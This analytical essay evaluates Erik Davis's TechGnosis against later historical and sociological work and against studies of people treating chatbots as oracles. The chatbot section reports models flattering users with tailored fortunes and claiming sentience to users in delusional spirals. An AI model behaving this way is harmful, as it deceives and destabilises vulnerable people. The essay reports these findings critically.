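Some admirers are less restrained than Davis. Doyle, in UnHerd, applies the book to the excitement about artificial intelligence in 2023, and says that people project sentience and ill will onto a technology that "can never possess such qualities". The claim about projection is Davis's, but Doyle adds the claim that the technology can never have these qualities. The first claim doesn't support the second, because people can project a quality onto something whether or not it has that quality.

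### Do the fantasies stay the same?

Brown praised Davis for showing that the metaphysics of information culture had stayed "remarkably constant over the centuries". A historian may consider this a weakness. Sconce's *Haunted Media* (2000) also examines the association of new media with ghosts and spirits, but it covers only the United States and begins with the telegraph. Andreas Kitzmann, who reviewed the book for *Postmodern Culture* in 2002, preferred it to *TechGnosis* for this reason. Kitzmann suggested that a "grand narrative" is central to Davis's book, and quoted Sconce's view that tales of haunted media matter "not as timeless expressions of some undying electronic superstition" but as a language for discussing people's changing relations with technology.

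Sconce finds three stories that Americans have told repeatedly for 150 years. In one, a person's consciousness leaves the body and travels to a distant place. In another, an electronic world exists beyond the material one. In the third, machines are alive. He argues that each period used these stories for its own purposes, so the differences between periods are more informative than the similarities.

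In Sconce's account, as Kitzmann reports it, many Spiritualist mediums were women, and contemporaries thought women more sensitive and so better suited to receiving messages from elsewhere. The comparison with the telegraph lent the mediums some of the authority of science, which for a time brought them respect and status. Later, doctors and psychoanalysts classed the same sensitivity as a disorder. The stories about early radio were more melancholy, with amateurs searching a vast "etheric ocean" for faint voices and sometimes hearing the dead. After broadcasting companies turned radio into a standardised service, pulp writers imagined the airwaves full of invading aliens, which Sconce reads partly as resentment of the change. With television, ghosts seemed to live inside the set.

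A constant human impulse cannot explain any of these shifts, because it was present before and after each of them, though it may explain why people tell ghost stories about media at all. Sconce's link between alien invasions and the control of radio is as much an interpretation as anything in Davis. But he ties each story to a date and a circumstance, so another historian could check whether the stories changed when the circumstances did.

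Davis was reading *Haunted Media* during the Well discussion. He called it "OK", but was annoyed that it covered much of his nineteenth-century ground without citing him, and thought its later chapters fell back on routine analysis of television shows. He accepted its main point, though, and tried applying it to the fears about mobile phones and power lines that his interviewer had raised. He said these were far from the Spiritualists' celestial telegraph because people now feared that something invisible was penetrating and rewriting the body. This is the kind of change Sconce asks for, but Davis did not say what had caused it, and in the same reply he described the modern fears as continuing "the same sort of intuitions". He also said he was bored with the "relentless historicizing" of cultural studies.

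### The trouble with "gnostic"

Historians of early Christianity have a more basic doubt about whether Gnosticism, the ancient movement in Davis's title, was a single movement at all. Michael Williams argued in *Rethinking "Gnosticism"* (1996) that scholars had grouped together ancient teachers and texts that do not share the group's supposedly defining features, such as hatred of the body and rejection of the world. He proposed replacing the category with a narrower one for writings in which a lesser being than the highest God creates the world. Karen King, in *What Is Gnosticism?* (2003), traced the modern category to early Christian writers who were defining heresy in order to condemn it, and argued that later scholars had adopted many of their assumptions. Neither book is a reply to Davis, since Williams's appeared two years before *TechGnosis* and King's is about the study of ancient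 religion.

Brown had noticed part of the problem in his Salon review. He wrote that Gnosticism never became a state religion and so had no official canon, and that heresy, like tax evasion, "is an invention of bureaucracies". He thought this was an advantage for Davis. He called Gnosticism an "open standard", which people can implement in many ways, and said this makes it easier to be a Gnostic today than to follow a religion with more precise doctrines. But the same looseness also makes it easier for a critic to find Gnostics anywhere.

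Reviewers disagreed about what Davis meant by "gnostic". The Kirkus Reviews critic praised him for distinguishing the ancient religion from a general sense of the word, which the critic took to mean anything outside the mainstream, a definition that would include a flat-earth society. The critic also thought Davis compared the two senses to "soul" and "spirit", but seems to have confused two distinctions. In the passage Doyle quotes, Davis uses that pair for analogue and digital media. Reilly, writing in First Things, described gnostics as wanting freedom from matter, complete personal autonomy and some kind of immortality. He knew that the word had become a term of abuse, but wrote that it was hard to find a better one for the rejection he saw online of all restraints, whether from society, God or physics.

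Davis's distinction between Gnosticism and a gnostic type can survive Williams's argument. Anyone may define a type, such as people who hope to escape the body through knowledge, and ask whether the Extropians belong to it. The answer doesn't depend on whether ancient Gnostics formed one movement. But if they did not, there is no single ancient pattern to return, and the book's suggestion that something very old has come back through the computer is much less convincing. King's argument bears on the word's tone, since a label that began as an accusation is likely to sound like one. This may be part of why Max More objected to a religious reading of his movement.

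### Sociologists test the idea

A few scholars have taken the book as a source of hypotheses. In *Revenge of the machines* (2001), the Dutch sociologist Stef Aupers takes up Davis's suggestion that some computer experts see their machines as animated forces, much as animists see trees and rocks. He calls this and a similar idea from a Dutch anthropologist "loose speculations", and looks for evidence in *Wired* from 1993 to 2000. He counts people as animists only if they attribute subjective qualities to objects, believe that the objects act on human life independently, and feel fear, fascination or awe towards them. In his view, artificial intelligence researchers do not qualify, because they deliberately build humanlike traits into their machines and so have an objective reason to describe them that way.

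Aupers found much that meets the first two conditions. Contributors to Wired wrote that household surroundings would "come alive" with sensors, and that programs on the internet were evolving beyond their makers' control. He chose the magazine because it was respected and secular, so animism in its pages could hardly be marginal. But Wired had published Davis's article on technopagans in 1995, in the middle of the period he studied, and its enthusiasm for machines was not typical of the press. Some of the language is also self-aware. The writer who said that software "bots" have feelings added that the feelings might be only clever algorithms.

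The interviews in *‘Reality Sucks’* (Aupers and Houtman, 2005) are stronger evidence, because the interviewees describe their own experience. Aupers talked to computer specialists in Silicon Valley. One programmer said that the online game Ultima Online "definitely has a spiritual dimension" for her, and was like real life except that nobody has to pay the rent. A virtual-reality expert described walking straight through a colleague's digital body and feeling like a spirit. Four interviewees were Extropians. One thought that a copy of his mind in a computer "maps out the notion of being souls", and another said, "I will become a god!" Their statements weaken More's protest that the religious reading comes from outside, at least for some members of his movement.

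Aupers selected these people because they already tended to see virtual reality as spiritual, and one of them was Mark Pesce, Davis's main subject in 1995. Their answers therefore cannot show how common the attitude was among programmers. The article also misdates classical gnosticism, placing it around the third century B.C., after the decline of the Roman empire. The movements flourished several centuries later than that, under the empire. The sociologists do see an important difference between the ancient gnostics, who wanted to be saved from the material world, and these specialists, who expect a product of human engineering to save them.

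Aupers and Houtman conclude that Davis and similar writers described a real religious change, and that it counts against the theory that technology drives religion out. Jeremy Stolow (2005), quoted in *Disenchantment revisited*, attacks the same theory from the side of media history, though he doesn't mention Davis in that passage. He observes that some people tell the story as a loss of meaning and others as a liberation from church and court, but that both assume modern communication dissolves religious authority. This supports the persistence claim, but Davis might not welcome Aupers and Houtman's dating of the change to the 1990s. They say the counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s had mostly treated technology as the enemy of the spirit, with a few exceptions such as Timothy Leary. If so, the connection between technology and spirituality weakened and then recovered within a few decades,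 which is closer to Sconce's history than to a constant impulse.

### Noble's Christian engineers

The historian David Noble made a bolder version of the inspiration claim in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), published a year before *TechGnosis*. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes his claim that technology and faith "are merged, and always have been". He said he meant this "literally and historically", not that machines inspire awe as churches do or that technology has become a substitute religion with its own priests. The Symbolic World's *Technology and the Return of the Old Gods* quotes his remark that the late twentieth-century enthusiasm for technology and revival of fundamentalist faith were only "seemingly incompatible". The faith he had in mind was Christianity, especially the hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost, and he traced it from medieval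 monks to the engineers of the American space programme.

Noble ruled out metaphor, so he can't defend his thesis as Davis does, by saying he is looking for resonances. He has to show that particular inventors took up projects, or designed them differently, because of their beliefs. Showing that they were Christians is not enough, because nearly everyone in Europe and America was Christian for most of the period.

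The two books also differ over which religion is involved, and their accounts can be tested against the beliefs themselves. Christians traditionally expect God to raise and perfect the body, while Davis's gnostics want to leave it behind. An engineer who hopes to restore human powers to what they were before the Fall fits Noble's account, but the Extropian who looked forward to being "transmitted across the universe as bits, instead of a body" fits Davis's much better.

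## Which readings have held up

### The telegraph and the séance

Later historians have mostly confirmed Davis's link between Spiritualism and the telegraph, and they describe it more concretely than he does. Stolow, in *Techno-Religious Imaginaries*, argues that the telegraph gave Spiritualists an infrastructure as well as a metaphor. The movement had no priesthood to spread it. People set up their own circles after reading about séances in the popular press, which was growing quickly because of steam presses and news sent by wire. The telegraph therefore helped Spiritualism spread even among followers who never thought of a medium as a kind of telegraph operator.

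Davis hears the Fox sisters' knocks as an echo of Morse code, but that reading now looks weaker. Geoghegan (2016), in *Mind the Gap*, found no comparison between spirit-rapping and the electrical telegraph earlier than 1850, two years after the knocking began. He traces the scare to local conditions. The Foxes' hamlet had no railway, families came and went, neighbours distrusted one another, and a former servant remembered a peddler who had gone missing. Spiritualism "did not imitate media", he writes, but offered a way to bridge the gaps that half-built networks left. Someone may have made the comparison in 1848 without writing it down, but the telegraph seems to have shaped how Spiritualists explained the knocks and probably did not inspire the knocks themselves.

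The projection claim needs qualifying too, because some of the people who built the lines encouraged others to see magic in them. Stolow, in *telegraph*, retells a story from the 1881 memoir of James Gamble, who laid much of the network on the Pacific coast. At the opening of the San José office, Gamble hid a message under the table and began working the key, and the crowd rushed outside to see the envelope travel along the wire. They concluded that he had a captive spirit working for him. Gamble was telling a funny story at their expense, so they may have been less credulous than he made out. But if the story is even roughly true, his trick helped lead them to that conclusion.

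Stolow also describes John Murray Spear, a minister who in 1854 announced plans for a "soul-blending telegraph", which he believed the spirit of Benjamin Franklin had given him. Pairs of mediums in high towers were to send thoughts between continents. In *The Spiritual Nervous System*, Stolow argues that there is no clear basis for separating Spiritualist talk of cables and circuits from legitimate science, and that rejecting such talk is ultimately a political act. This goes too far, because anyone could check a telegraph line by asking the person at the other end what had arrived, whereas Spear's design was never built or tested.

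The boldest later support for the inspiration claim concerns television. Andriopoulos (2005), in *Psychic Television*, calls research on clairvoyance a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for the invention, and adds that the emerging technology shaped the occult research in turn. *Fernsehen*, now the ordinary German word for television, appeared in a journal of animal magnetism in 1820. The shared word suggests that the two fields influenced each other, but it is much weaker evidence that television would not have been invented without the research on clairvoyance. Alexander Bain had the idea of scanning an image line by line in 1843, engineers working on undersea telegraph cables discovered by chance in 1873 that selenium responds to light, and Paul Nipkow registered his scanning disk in 1884. Luck and ordinary engineering seem enough to explain each of these steps. The inspiration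 claim is still plausible for the language and some of the enthusiasm, but it is unproven for the apparatus.

### Cyberspace stops being somewhere else

In 1998 Davis could treat cyberspace as an otherworld on the far side of the screen. By the 2015 afterword, he thought this picture was fading. Manufacturers were putting cheap sensors, chips and wireless links into everyday objects, so the network was now in the same rooms and streets as its users. Davis gives no figures, but someone with a phone in their pocket doesn't feel that they "enter" the internet. The otherworld reading described the experience of a particular decade well, but it has dated, as Sconce would expect, because the fantasy depended on the equipment of that decade.

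Davis replaces it with what he calls "anxious animism". He expected people to treat automated objects as having minds of their own, or as fronts for criminals and governments. Only the second fear can be right, since a doorbell camera has no mind but a stranger could be watching through it. Davis connects both fears to paranoia because nobody can know all the hidden systems and interests at work. Anyone who tries to map them has to fill the gaps with imagination, and their theories become more occult. This explains well why such theories get stranger as they grow, but it doesn't help anyone tell which are true.

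Davis's example of a fiction that affects real life is Slender Man, a faceless figure in a black suit who first appeared in a doctored playground photograph on a comedy website. Other people added images, videos and stories. Then two twelve-year-old girls in Wisconsin stabbed a classmate to please him. Davis says the girls' possible mental instability "is not really the point", because he is interested in how fast the internet turned a joke into folklore. But their mental state matters if the case is meant to show what online fictions do to people. Many people saw the same pictures and hurt nobody, so something about these two girls has to be part of the explanation.

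### What Davis expected in 1998

Davis wrote in *Techgnostic Times* that he never aimed to predict the future. But in the Salon interview with Sirius, he put on what he called his "pointed prophet's hat" and made predictions.

Davis expected fringe groups like Heaven's Gate and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, to keep mixing apocalyptic hopes with technology. This was a safe forecast because he gave no number or date. In *Cybernetic Esoterica* (2026), an interview with Nicole Magnolia for the magazine State of the Art, he cites the Zizians, a small offshoot of the Bay Area's rationalist movement that police have linked to several killings, to show that a commitment to being extremely rational doesn't protect people from strange beliefs. The Zizians fit his forecast fairly well, but one group in nearly thirty years is too little evidence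 of a trend.

Davis was much more specific about machines, predicting that the prospect of artificial life and machine consciousness would stir up "fears, fantasies and polytheistic projections" as people were seduced into treating lively machines as persons. This is the best of his 1998 predictions, and the chatbot studies below support most of it. "Polytheistic" fits less well, because many of the users in those studies became attached to one chatbot and did not imagine many gods.

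Davis was wrong, or at least early, about where "the real questions" would come from. In 1998 he expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to force people to ask what they are here for. In *Existential*, a June 2026 essay for his newsletter Burning Shore, he discusses expensive longevity medicine and growing pressure to edit the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children. But AI dominates the essay, from the programmers working with teams of AI agents to his own doubts about whether to go on writing. He ends up asking "what the hell is this human thing we are?", which is close to the question he expected, but he is asking it mainly because of AI.

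### Chatbots as oracles

Davis said in 2023 that *TechGnosis* "did not dwell much on artificial intelligence per se". He had learned that the book was among nearly 200,000 texts in a data set that companies had used to train AI systems. Any success it has in explaining AI therefore comes from its general account of how people enchant machines, not from predictions about chatbots.

Magnolia asked Davis about people who use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to reach what they feel are oracles, demons or gods. He said that twenty years ago he would have expected people to do "all this esoteric stuff" with an advanced AI, but he was surprised by how mainstream it had become. He blames the collapse of a shared, rational picture of the world, which leaves people to navigate by association, as astrologers do when they link things that resemble each other. He adds that language models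 also work by association between words, though he warns against taking the comparison too far. That warning is needed because developers train a model's associations against enormous amounts of real text, and tarot readings have no comparable correction.

It is hard to say how common it is to treat chatbots as oracles. According to the headline of Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), one in ten Americans are reviving prophecy, but the figure comes from a Pew survey and is the share who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. In the article itself, which is more careful, the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue that chatbots gain authority partly because nobody can see how they reach their answers, just as diviners rely on random procedures that nobody can explain. This may be part of the reason, but people also trust doctors and satellite navigation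 without understanding them, mostly because the advice tends to work.

Divination was common before people used chatbots for it. *Interpretive Cultures* (2026), a study of AI-assisted tarot, cites a 2025 Pew finding that 30% of Americans consult astrology, tarot or a fortune teller at least once a year. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) calls divination one of the most prominent uses of generative AI among young people in China, and notes that its social effects depend on people having some faith in it.

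In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much users trust fortunes told by these models. They coded 1,045 posts from two Chinese social media platforms and interviewed 20 users. Many people gave the model their birth details and told it to act as a master of Bazi, a traditional system based on the date and time of birth. About 28% of the posts expressed trust in the results, 36% were sceptical and 6% rejected them outright, while most of the rest didn't address the matter. In the interviews, 17 of the 20 users noticed that the model tailored its answers to what they wanted to hear, and some welcomed this. The predictions rarely changed anyone's decision but sometimes changed its timing. One person who was already worried about resigning was advised not to leave in 2025, and stayed.

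The posts came from searches for AI fortune-telling, so they can't show how many people do it. But they show that a practice can persist, and even flourish, among people who only half believe in it. Spiritualism may have been similar. An endorsement on Penn State University Press's page for Simone Natale's *Supernatural Entertainments* credits séances with helping to create modern show business, and people could enjoy a séance without believing in spirits. For the persistence claim, this means counting users will overstate the number of believers.

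Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied people whose belief was wholehearted. They collected the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group, and had a language model label 391,562 messages for 28 features. On a sample, its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient and discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with it. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

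The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and say that the sample is not representative, so the study can't show how often chatbots lead to such beliefs. It adds to Davis's account by showing how the machine takes part in the exchange. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or sentience, and such claims appeared in about 21% of all chatbot messages. They were also more likely to appear soon after a user had treated the chatbot as a person. A nineteenth-century patient who believed that enemies were telephoning suggestions into his brain got no confirmation from the telephone, whereas a chatbot can confirm a user's belief in its next message. "Projection" no longer quite fits, since the word suggests that the machine contributes nothing.

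Davis tells Magnolia that he takes "a middle way" on whether the machines are conscious. He doesn't think lifelike behaviour shows that a model is conscious, but he also rejects the view that a model is only an algorithm choosing the next word. He is comfortable saying that everything people report comes down to language, but he considers language stranger than most people think, since speakers inherit it from outside themselves and it can seem almost like an entity. This doesn't settle whether the machines are conscious, because language could be that strange whether or not a model feels anything.

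### Does a religious ancestry make a forecast false?

Readers can easily turn a book like *TechGnosis* into an argument against forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Farrell (2025) clearly compares hopes for AI to alchemy in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. He describes "AI" and "transhumanist" as new terms for "rather older ambitions". Alchemists also dreamed of endless wealth and youth, and the emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on their search for the Philosopher's Stone. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is now supposed to do what they hoped the Stone would do, including raise the dead.

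This is persuasive as a history of what people wish for, but it counts against the forecasts only if a wish's age shows that it is futile, which it doesn't. Rudolf's alchemists failed because chemical methods cannot turn one element into another, not because their dream was old. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other elements by nuclear methods. The 1880 prediction that the telephone would let anyone call anyone else also sounded utopian, and it was largely right.

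Religious language would count against a forecast if people used it more often about imaginary changes than about real ones. Davis gives a reason to doubt that they do in *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023), also from Burning Shore, where he writes that people shaken by a new technology turn to myth for comfort. They would presumably do so whether the upheaval was real or imagined.

The ancestry does justify some caution. Prophets have announced the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a new announcement deserves scepticism, and a forecaster who longs to live for ever may be too easily convinced. Both are reasons to examine the evidence independently of the people presenting it. The important questions are how quickly AI systems are improving and whether they can take over the research that improves them, and studying what the alchemists wanted can't answer either.

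Davis's 2023 essay came out two years before Farrell's review, but it is the nearest thing to a reply from him. He had once suspected that talk of existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, was "a species of Silicon Valley hype". After about six months of reading, he was frightened, and he thought that critics who dismissed the risk as hype were missing larger questions about intelligence, language and the self. This explains why exposing the hype can't settle the matter, though it doesn't show that the danger is real.

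Davis still finds AI developers' beliefs relevant. He compares leaving AI to people who expect the Singularity with leaving public land to Christians who think conservation is pointless because the rapture is near. This is a better use of those beliefs' religious ancestry than citing it to refute forecasts. People who think an outcome is fated may take less care over it, which would be a problem whether or not the forecast was correct.

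By 2026 Davis was taking the dangers even more seriously. In *Existential* he repeats the argument of *TechGnosis* that people have been altering themselves with technology for millennia, but he calls the present "an extraordinary bifurcation point" that only the language of existential risk is large enough to describe. He also places people's dread of AI in a religious tradition, alongside the dark night of the soul. He evidently sees no conflict between giving a fear a religious history and thinking it is justified.

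In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in September, Davis (2026) returns to an optimistic essay of that name by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Davis cannot imagine the promised benefits outweighing the harms now becoming visible. If AI makes cancer research ten or a hundred times better, he argues, it will do the same for scams, surveillance and weapons. He adds that even good changes might come too fast for people to keep a shared sense of reality, and he calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "a runaway train". These arguments are about what the technology would do, so they don't depend on its mythology. But they are less precise than they sound, because AI could also strengthen defences against scams and weapons, and Davis doesn't say why the attackers should gain more.
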